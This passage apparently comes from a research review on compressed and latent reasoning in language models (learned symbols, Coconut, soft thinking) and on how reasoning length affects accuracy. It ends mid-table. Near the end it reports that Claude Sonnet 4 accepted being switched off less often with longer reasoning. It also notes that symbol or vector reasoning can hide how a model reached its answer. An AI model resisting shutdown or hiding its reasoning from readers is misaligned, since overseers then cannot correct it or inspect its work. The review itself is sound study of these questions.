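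The symbol frequencies are the weakest evidence. During reinforcement learning, the symbol F became far more common than the rest, and the distribution came to resemble that of human languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare. But random typing, as in Miller's monkey example, also produces a few common words and many rare ones. Uneven use also makes the symbols less dense. If F made up half of all symbols and the other 63 were equally common, each symbol would carry about 4 bits on average instead of 6.

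In a language, a symbol should mean roughly the same thing in different problems and combine with other symbols in regular ways. Ramji and colleagues leave the study of these properties to later work, so nobody yet knows whether F has a meaning or what it is.

Learned symbols don't remove the ambiguity of a question, and they can hide how the model resolved it, as one of the paper's examples shows. The question gives a triangle ABC with sides a = 13, b = 14 and c = 15 and asks for the altitude from corner A to side b. By the usual convention, side b ends at A, so the altitude would be zero. The written trace includes this problem and the assumption that b must be the opposite side, which leads to the answer 12. The model with symbols also answers 12, but nobody can tell from its trace whether it detected the problem.

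### Vectors in place of tokens

Choosing a token discards information. Suppose a model reads "They add 5 computers to 4 rooms" and assigns a probability of 55% to a total of 5 and 45% to a total of 20. Once it writes "5", later steps receive only the 5. It could write "5 or 20", but that would take extra tokens. A vector might keep both possibilities in a single forward pass.

There are two main ways to attempt this. The first, used in *Soft Thinking* (2025), needs no training. The software multiplies each token's input vector by the token's probability and gives the model the sum as its next input, here 0.55 × e(5) + 0.45 × e(20), where e is a token's input vector. *Soft Thinking* reports better accuracy and shorter reasoning on maths and programming problems.

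Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the other method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut skips the probabilities and feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input. The model has to learn how to use such vectors, so training begins with ordinary written solutions. In the next stage, one or two vectors replace the first written step. Later stages replace the second step, the third and so on, until the model reasons only in vectors.

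The table shows the results for GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, the model might have to decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, given that all daxes are wugs, all wugs are blickets and Rex is a dax. The puzzles also include many statements that don't lead to the answer, which makes them harder.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
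| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, trained in the same stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| No vectors or pauses, trained in the same stages | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning on ProsQA, but the gain must come mostly from the staged training, because models with meaningless pause tokens or nothing in place of the deleted reasoning steps did almost as well. On GSM8K the vectors did help, adding 10 points over pause tokens. Coconut used about 8 tokens and vectors per GSM8K problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning, but it was 9 points less accurate.

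### Searching several paths at once

A superposition is a vector that holds several alternatives at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that such vectors could be very useful for finding which points in a network of one-way links can be reached from a given start.

Suppose one-way doors lead from room A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. Can someone who starts in A get to E or to F? In the table, each letter in the middle column stands for that room's vector.

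| Step | Continuous thought | A possible written search |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A |
| 1 | (A + B + C) / √3 | B |
| 2 | (A + B + C + D + E) / √5 | D, a dead end |
| 3 | Answer: E | Back to C |
| 4 | | E |

In general, if V_c is the set of points within c steps of the start and u_v is the vector for point v, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c

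Two layers are enough to compute each thought from the previous one. The first layer copies the two ends of every link to a single position. The second finds the links that start at a point already in the thought and adds the points they lead to. The network then removes weak traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal weight. At the end, it compares the thought with E and F and picks the stronger match.

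The number of thoughts needed is at most the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points. The best known method with written tokens takes on the order of n² steps for n points. Zhu and colleagues didn't prove that written reasoning needs that many steps, and they list the question as an open problem.

The proof also requires every token's vector to be perpendicular to all the others, so each vector needs at least as many entries as there are tokens. The construction uses three times as many. With Qwen's vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, each vector would need more than 450,000 entries, while vectors in a typical 8-billion-parameter model have about 4,096. Nearly perpendicular vectors would need far fewer entries, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

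More general theorems show advantages for both vectors and written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) finds that, under standard assumptions, reasoning in vectors solves some parallel problems in fewer steps than written reasoning can. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) considers networks that repeat their layers but carry only a little information from one round to the next. If another widely held conjecture is true, these networks can't solve some serial problems that written reasoning can. Written reasoning can solve them because its tokens accumulate and serve as memory. Coconut's vectors also accumulate, so this limit presumably doesn't apply to Coconut.

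### What trained models do with the vectors

Some small models learn to search this way. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA puzzles, with a separate token for each concept. The network solved nearly all of the puzzles with continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, a two-layer network solved about 75% and a twelve-layer network solved 83%. The continuous thoughts were closest to the vectors of the reachable points, as the theory predicts. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training produces such thoughts.

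Hao and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in GPT-2, which had already learned from ordinary text. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability after the first thought, 33%, to a concept called "lempus". After the second, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which is on a different branch, so it can't have committed to "lempus" after the first.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether models depend on the vectors by taking them away.

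| Model | ProsQA accuracy with vectors | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, already trained on text | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, already trained on text | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, already trained on text | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The models pretrained on English had learned to find the answer in a single pass. The answer was already the most likely concept in the first vector, and the later vectors repeated it. Only the models trained from scratch needed their vectors, which kept several possible next steps open.

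This result fits Hao and colleagues' finding that pause tokens did nearly as well on ProsQA. It doesn't explain the 10 points that vectors added on GSM8K, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried other tasks and also found little sign of reasoning. Disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on the output, and on general-knowledge and fact-combining questions the models exploited accidental patterns in the data.

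Soft thinking fares no better. In QwQ-32B, one token usually had nearly all the weight in a mixture. The average entropy was about 0.26 bits, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a mixture with its most probable token, the network's internal vectors barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction). The more even mixtures tended to be between alternatives such as two prepositions or two kinds of bracket, rather than different ways of solving a problem.

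*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) likewise found that models mostly follow the most probable token in a mixture. Adding randomness to the mixtures improved results on eight tests, which suggests that soft thinking may work better when it is more like ordinary sampling, where the model sometimes picks a less probable token. Training doesn't remove every difficulty. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to soft thinking, notes that a model's reasoning can degrade or become repetitive when it is given unfamiliar mixtures.

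### Why mixtures collapse

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) and others have looked for ways around the problem, and Backour (2026) studied why it occurs in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. Backour gave models a mixture of three words with obvious colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked what colour it was. A model that preserved the mixture would give "red" a probability of 50%, but the models gave it 99.5% on average.

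Training on text makes networks worse at preserving a mixture of two tokens. Backour scored this ability from 0, where the network switches abruptly from one token to the other at the halfway point, to 1, where it preserves the mixture perfectly. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13, while networks of the same designs with random weights scored 0.82 and 0.61. The larger model may have scored lower because it has learned to tell tokens apart more sharply.

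A mixture would collapse even in a network that preserved it perfectly in every layer, because the software turns the network's scores into probabilities before making the next mixture. Let w be the share of the first alternative, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even mixture and 1 or −1 for a pure one. If neither alternative has an overall advantage, then

u_next = tanh(L × u / 2)

L measures how strongly each alternative favours its own continuation. The odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, when L = 4 and about 2.7 to 1 when L = 1. The table shows the share of "5 computers", which starts at 55%, with the other 45% on "20 computers".

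| Step | L = 4 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 82% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 50.2% |

When L is above 2, a small majority grows until it dominates. When L is below 2, the shares drift towards one half, which erases the information about which alternative was more likely. The original 55% is lost in both cases. L was mostly above 2 in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B.

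This argument applies to soft thinking but not to Coconut, which never turns its vectors into probabilities. Even where the argument applies, a model can still keep two readings of a question open by writing "5 or 20" in ordinary tokens.

### Combining text, symbols and vectors

Discrete symbols avoid some of the problems of continuous vectors because each symbol stays the same whenever the model reads it. *SCOPE* (2026) tested a 135-million-parameter model that had to pass information through several steps. Later steps could read the information correctly only about 2% of the time when the model used continuous vectors, so the researchers switched to symbols. This result comes from one small model with two training runs, but it is consistent with the other failures.

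Several methods turn vectors into symbols by vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. *Token Assorted* (DiJia Su and colleagues, 2025) used this to compress part of the written reasoning into symbols and left the rest as text. The symbols in Abstract Chain-of-Thought, by contrast, don't have to reproduce a written solution, so the model has more freedom in how it reasons, but its reasoning is harder to understand.

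In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the symbols readable. Their software renders the written reasoning as an image, compresses the image into vectors with a network built for reading scanned text, and replaces each vector with a symbol. A second network learns to turn the symbols back into words. During reinforcement learning, the model gets one reward if its own answer is right and another if a separate model can solve the problem from the decoded words. Readers can inspect the decoded words, but these may not match how the model uses the symbols.

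Chang and colleagues report compression of up to 20 times and better accuracy than earlier methods that reason without text. Some of those methods are weak baselines. In their comparison on school maths problems, Qwen3-4B scored 16.9% with Coconut, one of the earlier methods, compared with 27.4% when it answered directly and 83.1% with written reasoning.

Xie and colleagues also use vectors, but only for predictable text, in *Selective Latent Thinking*. A small network drafts the next few words, and a filter determines how much of the draft is reliable. The software compresses that part into a single vector, and the model writes the rest as usual. With Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the number of written tokens by 58.4% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

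Accuracy depended heavily on which text was compressed. On a set of school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, Qwen3-4B scored 54.7% with full written reasoning, 17.3% when arbitrary stretches of text were compressed, and 51.8% when the numbers stayed as text. In "So they add 5 × 4 = 20 computers", for example, a vector can safely replace "So they add", but the model still needs to write the 20. Merging digits into larger tokens had similarly hurt performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

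## Experiments on whether longer reasoning gives better answers

Models clearly do better at maths when they write out their working. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025), GPT-4o scored 42% on a set of maths questions when it gave only the answer and 81% when it reasoned first. It is much less clear whether long reasoning beats short reasoning. The best recent experiments suggest that using more words for the same steps makes little difference, that extra checking sometimes helps, and that an unusually long reasoning trace is mostly a sign that the model is having difficulty. Even the 2026 experiments mostly used open models from 2025, so the lengths they report may not apply to the strongest current systems.

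### Why raw correlations mislead

Models write longer reasoning traces on hard problems, and they also get hard problems wrong more often. Across a whole test, longer traces will therefore tend to be associated with wrong answers, even if every extra token makes a correct answer more likely.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by sorting competition maths problems according to how often a model solved them. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's output.

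| Problems | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 4,900 | 13,700 |
| Middle third | 10,900 | 17,300 |
| Hardest third | 14,400 | 15,800 |

Hard problems need more reasoning, since correct attempts at them take about three times as many tokens as correct attempts at easy problems. But among both hard and easy problems, correct attempts are shorter than incorrect ones.

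Studies that pool all problems can't separate these effects. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to the MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short traces and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest tenth, only a few points below its peak. Neither result shows how accurate the model would have been if it had written less about the same problems.

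So an experiment has to vary the length on the same problem, and even that may not show whether length affects accuracy. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem and found that the longer ones were less accurate. The long answers usually contained an early mistake, such as a wrong approach, from which the model seldom recovered, and in those cases the mistake caused both the length and the wrong answer.

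### Changing the length by instruction

Lee and colleagues gave five models 31 instructions, such as "be concise", "do not use proper grammar" or a limit on the number of words. The table shows some results on maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

| Instruction | Tokens, GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Tokens, GPT-4o mini | Accuracy, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 9 | 41.8% | 6 | 32.4% |
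| Bullet points | 185 | 75.0% | 128 | 63.0% |
| No proper grammar | 189 | 78.8% | 119 | 61.0% |
| Only numbers or equations | 221 | 79.4% | 189 | 68.8% |
| Abbreviate words | 275 | 74.2% | 259 | 56.6% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80.4% | 418 | 74.8% |
| Think step by step | 585 | 80.8% | 506 | 75.0% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose 37 points with its first 180 or so tokens of reasoning and only 2 more with the next 400. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on the length of the reasoning and hardly at all on its style, because almost all the instructions for how to reason fall on a single curve of accuracy against length.

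The table supports this only roughly. GPT-4o mini did 12 points worse with abbreviated words than with equations, although it wrote 70 more tokens. Abbreviations also don't save many tokens, probably because a tokenizer splits an unfamiliar string such as "slvng" into several pieces. The exceptions to the curve are as useful as the curve to anyone designing a terser notation, because they show that some ways of shortening text are worse than others.

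Lee and colleagues explain the curve with what they call token complexity. For a given model and question, this is a threshold τ such that

the answer is correct if, and only if, the reasoning has at least τ tokens.

The estimate of τ for a question is the cut-off length that best separates right answers from wrong ones among the model's 31 responses. For one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cut-off was about 53 tokens and misclassified only two of the 31 responses. Averaged over all questions, the cut-off classified 90 to 97% of responses correctly, depending on the model and test.

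Those percentages are less impressive than they seem. If 28 of 31 responses to a question are right, a cut-off that predicts success for every response is about 90% accurate, regardless of length. Lee and colleagues also tested each cut-off on the same responses they used to fit it.

If the hypothesis holds, the minimum average number of tokens per question that a model needs to reach its best accuracy is the average of its token complexities, counting questions it never solves as zero. GPT-4o writes far more than this minimum.

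| Test | Think step by step | Be concise | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 635 | 505 | 172 |
| MMLU-Pro maths | 586 | 415 | 121 |
| GSM8K | 266 | 190 | 24 |

To reach the minimum, a model would have to know in advance how much reasoning each question needs. Asking GPT-4o to guess this amount first didn't help. The length of its reasoning then had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the estimated complexities, compared with 0.54 when it was only told to ignore grammar. With a perfect answer checker, the model came close to the minimum by first answering without reasoning, then reasoning at length only if the checker rejected the answer.

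Token complexity describes one model writing in its existing vocabulary, whereas the theorems on serial steps are about the problem itself. With superword tokens, the same text would take fewer tokens, so the threshold would fall without the model reasoning any less.

Other experiments that used instructions to vary the length of reasoning found that accuracy can also fall when the reasoning gets long. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest mistakes on GSM8K and MATH-500 when the prompt led it to write an intermediate amount. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy also peaked at an intermediate length, which it calls the critical length, on ten logic and tracking tasks. These peaks may partly reflect the wording of the prompts, because an instruction to write more can also change how a model reasons.

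### Forcing a model to stop or continue

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses budget forcing to control how long a model reasons. Software outside the model either cuts the reasoning off at a limit or, when the model is about to stop, adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. The extra reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems.

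*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) re-examined the method and found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from tests in which the software cut the models' reasoning off. Models did worse when cut off, which made longer reasoning look better by comparison. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects, because a model could switch back and forth between two answers.

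Cutting off a reasoning trace can underestimate how well a model does with short reasoning. A model on course to write 5,000 tokens may have produced nothing useful by token 1,000, even if it could have solved the problem in 1,000 tokens when given that limit in advance. A less disruptive method stops the model once it appears confident in its answer. *Plan and Budget* (2025) reports that one such method, Certaindex, saved tokens but often lost accuracy by stopping too soon.

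### Choosing among several attempts

A model's answers to the same question vary in length by chance, so short and long answers can be compared without giving the model special instructions. Hassid and colleagues had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the shortest attempt, the longest and one chosen at random. The table shows averages over three maths competitions with 30 problems each.

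| Model | Accuracy, shortest | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, longest | Tokens, shortest | Tokens, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 7,083 | 19,098 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 5,791 | 19,233 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 10,109 | 21,867 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 12,750 | 24,615 |

The longest attempt did worst for every model on every competition. The shortest attempt's advantage over a random one was less consistent. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest attempts and 72.3% with random ones. On GPQA's science questions, DeepSeek R1's shortest attempts were no better than random ones (75.8% against 76.2%).

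The result is useful even if length doesn't itself cause wrong answers. Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts in parallel, stopping them all when the first three finish, and taking the majority answer of those three. For DeepSeek R1, at about 100,000 tokens per question, this was roughly 4% more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. The method saves time and improves on voting, but it uses far more tokens than a single attempt. Taking the shortest of 20 attempts uses 20 × 12,750 = 255,000 tokens, while one random attempt uses about 19,000.

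*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of a model's reasoning made little difference on questions it nearly always solved or nearly always failed. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as its average correct attempt, or slightly shorter.

### The same plan in more words

A trace can be long because it rambles or because the model went wrong, and none of these comparisons separates the two. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate them with 25 models. They sampled many attempts at each question and looked for pairs that followed the same plan but in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, without seeing the numbers in the traces.

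In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. When the attempts had matching plans, there was almost no correlation. The table shows how much more accurate the longer attempts were on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Because the results depend on the judge, Wang and Reid repeated the comparison with a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

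| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1's distilled models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, extra words either made no difference to the results or made them slightly worse. Some models without reasoning training did benefit on the easier GSM8K problems, where Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

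The researchers also labelled what the extra text did. Checking a result, or substituting it back into the problem, was more common when the longer attempt won than when it lost, but restating or elaborating a step was not. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who found more checking and recovery in correct traces and more repeated hedging in incorrect ones.

This is the most direct evidence on verbosity. More words per step don't seem to help a trained reasoning model, though additional steps might if they are checks. Matching the plans also excludes attempts in which a model abandoned one approach and succeeded with another, so the experiment can't show whether that kind of length helps.

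Wang and Reid also rewrote traces in concise and wordy versions with the same facts and calculations, hid the numbers, and had models finish the answer. The results give some support to the opposite view, that fuller wording helps. Models typically scored 1 to 4 points higher with the wordy versions, although many of the individual differences could be chance. When the concise versions were padded with fluent but irrelevant text, accuracy stayed close to the concise level. Models scored 2 to 25 points higher with fuller wording of about the same length as the padded versions.

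Wording mattered here partly because numbers were hidden. Removing the numbers from "5 × 4 = 20" leaves almost nothing, while a full sentence still shows that workers added computers each day. In a harsher test that hid every number, the advantage of wordy versions roughly tripled. Redundant wording protects a message against damage, much as saying "Alpha" and "Bravo" for A and B does on a noisy radio, but a model reading its own intact trace doesn't need that protection.

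### An optimal number of steps

A model can also divide the same calculation into more or fewer steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, trained small GPT-2 models to add lists of numbers, with control over how many additions went into each step. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 takes six steps with one addition each:

1 + 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, and so on to 28.

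With three additions per step, it takes two:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, then 10 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28.

An intermediate number of steps works best, because longer steps are harder to get right and each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. For sums with 24 additions, one model's accuracy was as follows.

| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 68% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% |
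| 8 | 3 | 94% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% |
| 5 | About 5 | 96% |

If the errors are independent, 68% accuracy over 24 steps implies 98.4% accuracy per step, and 96% over 5 steps implies 99.2%. The single additions were easier, yet each was less likely to be right, so accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. The model may also have lost its place more often in the longer text.

The optimal number of steps rose with the length of the sum and fell with the number of layers in the model. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, using 60 solutions of varied length for each problem. The best number of steps fell from 14 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. The true gap is probably smaller,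 because choosing the best length after seeing the scores favors lucky results, and these comparisons used only 30 problems.

If the trend continues, stronger models will need fewer written steps for the same problem. A denser vocabulary can't provide this kind of saving. The trend also means a trace that suits a large model may be too terse for a small one to learn from.

### Training models to write less

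Reinforcement learning with no reward for brevity moved the adding model towards five steps, the number at which it was most accurate. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems in the same way, and its reasoning became shorter and more accurate. DeepSeek R1's reasoning, by contrast, grew longer during training as its accuracy rose. Training that rewards only correct answers can therefore shorten or lengthen reasoning, presumably depending on whether the model starts with too many steps or too few.

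Length penalties, such as ORION's reward for short solutions, only push models toward shorter reasoning. They usually compare several attempts at the same problem. Training for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, measured each attempt's length against the shortest attempt, which may be a wrong answer that the model gave too soon. *ShorterBetter* (2025) uses the shortest correct attempt instead.

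In the ORION experiments, rewarding brevity without the special notation more than halved the length of the traces and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Much of the text was therefore nearly unnecessary for the trained model, though the training may also have taught it a more direct method. Rewarding brevity may affect how readable the traces are as well.

Training on short examples has had a smaller effect. Hassid and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems, for each of which QwQ-32B had written ten solutions. One copy learned from the shortest solution to each problem and the other from the longest. The copy trained on short solutions averaged 57.9% on the three maths competitions, and the copy trained on long ones averaged 56.0%. The first copy wrote only 8% fewer tokens than the second, and the 1.9-point gap on 90 problems could be chance.

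### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which they call inverse scaling. To vary the length, they either asked for a certain amount of reasoning in the prompt or had the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length.

The simplest task is to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90% when it was asked to reason at length. When the prompt contained irrelevant Python code instead, accuracy fell to about 80%. Its reasoning traces often included the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

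DeepSeek R1 seemed to do much worse on the fruit questions when it reasoned longer. With five distractions, its accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. But its accuracy did not decline this way when the prompt set the amount of reasoning. This suggests that R1 wrote more because it was already having trouble with the question, whereas extra reasoning did make Claude Opus 4 less accurate.

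Familiar wording caused a related failure. One question mentions the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models began to solve the well-known birthday puzzle, although the answer is 1. OpenAI's o3 did better when irrelevant statements made the puzzle harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated with grades at 0.73, far more strongly than sleep or stress did. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed this.

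Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on GSM8K and other ordinary arithmetic tests. The results varied between models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments show that extra reasoning can make an answer worse, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Swapped and scrambled reasoning

If reasoning helps because of its content, replacing it with nonsense should remove the benefit. In 2024 Mingyu Jin and colleagues reported that models did well with examples containing incorrect reasoning, provided the reasoning was long enough. Later studies trained models from scratch on tasks where a program can check every step.

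In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained three models to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search method, listing each square visited with its distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. One model learned from correct traces, one from traces that belonged to other mazes, and one from solutions alone. The table shows how many mazes each model solved.

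| Test | No trace | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes like those in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | – | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| Open, cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Irrelevant traces worked as well as correct ones, and both were far better than no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't come from the meaning a reader would find in the traces. The obvious alternative explanation is extra computation, as with filler dots.

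A model trained on correct traces may also do worse because it relies on them, so one error in several thousand tokens can spoil its answer, while a model trained on irrelevant traces has learned not to rely on what it wrote. However, the checks can't rule out that a trace describing the wrong maze carries some information about the right one, since the model might produce different tokens for different mazes.

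*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had a different result. It used artificial word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs in each manatee and the number of manatees in each marsh. Training covered problems with up to 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

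| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here, traces from other problems were worse than no trace. They gave the model as many extra passes, but those passes didn't help it work through a long chain of calculations. The theory of serial steps predicts this. A single pass was enough for many short problems, which is why the first column looks so much better than the others.

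Scrambling a few early sentences did no harm. The names and numbers were still there, though in the wrong order, and the first sentences often only repeat values from the question. So a trace can be useful without being a valid argument, but only if the information that later steps depend on is still available.

Even the model trained on correct traces didn't always write valid ones. With 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace, and with 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of those invalid traces had no grammar or arithmetic errors and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. For example, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands when both are 21.

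The answers of models trained on ordinary text do depend on the content of their reasoning traces. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions that combine several facts. The experimenters edited each trace and then had the model answer with all the source documents still available. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with a wrong one made 40 to 64% of previously correct answers wrong. Deleting a step did so for only 5 to 16%, and rewording the trace did much less damage than changing the answer.

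However, a model may copy an answer from its trace without depending on the reasoning that led to it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that many corruption experiments confuse copying the answer with depending on the reasoning, because damaging the end of a trace often damages a sentence that states the answer. The results from deleting steps are therefore better evidence about the reasoning, and they suggest that the model did not need most individual steps when it could consult the sources again.

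*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. It treats reasoning tokens as a record that carries a calculation from one pass to the next, and the model need not read that record the way an English speaker would. A scrambled sentence can still hold the numbers for the next step. On this view, a private code could work as well as English if it stored the same results and the model had learned to read it.

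### Mathematics, code, facts and open-ended tasks

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to mark and later steps depend on earlier ones. Programming shares some of these features. One task in *Critical Thinking* is to predict what a short program will output, and accuracy on it also peaked at a certain reasoning length.

There is less reason to expect longer reasoning to help with factual questions, because it can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned, though it can help the model combine facts or weigh evidence. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to judge whether a document supports a claim. Accuracy was highest with medium-length reasoning. With very short reasoning, the model accepted claims too readily because they shared words with the document, and with very long reasoning it rejected too many. *ThinknCheck* notes that the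 model also reasoned at greater length about harder claims, so length may not have caused the errors.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine everyday facts, Wang and Reid found that wordier reasoning lowered accuracy for two of four model families. Results on their small puzzles were also mixed. With wordier reasoning, OLMo-2-7B scored 28 points higher at joining letters taken from several words, while Qwen3-30B scored 21 points lower at following a coin through a series of flips.

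Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Neither change is an improvement in accuracy, because the question has no correct answer.

These experiments include little interpretive or creative writing. The closest evidence comes from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, on which written reasoning gave Ramji and colleagues' model only a small gain. A poem or a reading of a novel may benefit more from a plan or a second draft than from a chain of steps, and a judge's preference is a noisy measure of either. The case for long reasoning is therefore weakest for writing that depends heavily on ambiguity and tone, partly because few of these studies tested it.

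## What the reasoning and prose of deployed models show

Researchers deliberately designed or trained most of the terse languages described so far. Companies that sell models also benefit from shorter text, so their models might become terse without anyone planning it. There is some evidence that this has happened, since recent models write English with more of the constructions that slow human readers, and a few write odd shorthand during long reasoning. It's less clear how much of this comes from pressure to save tokens.

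### Harder English in replies

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) examines the replies that users see, not the reasoning traces. The text comes from nine large recent models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five small open ones. In the chats and coding sessions, another model played the user.

| Setting | Models | Text collected | Human comparison |
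|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 120 conversations, mostly of 12 replies | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 9 | 45 sessions of finding and fixing bugs | StackExchange, a question-and-answer site |
| Essays | 14 | 980 essays on school assignments | 2,934 highly rated student essays |

They then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. The examples come from their paper.

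| Feature | Example | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
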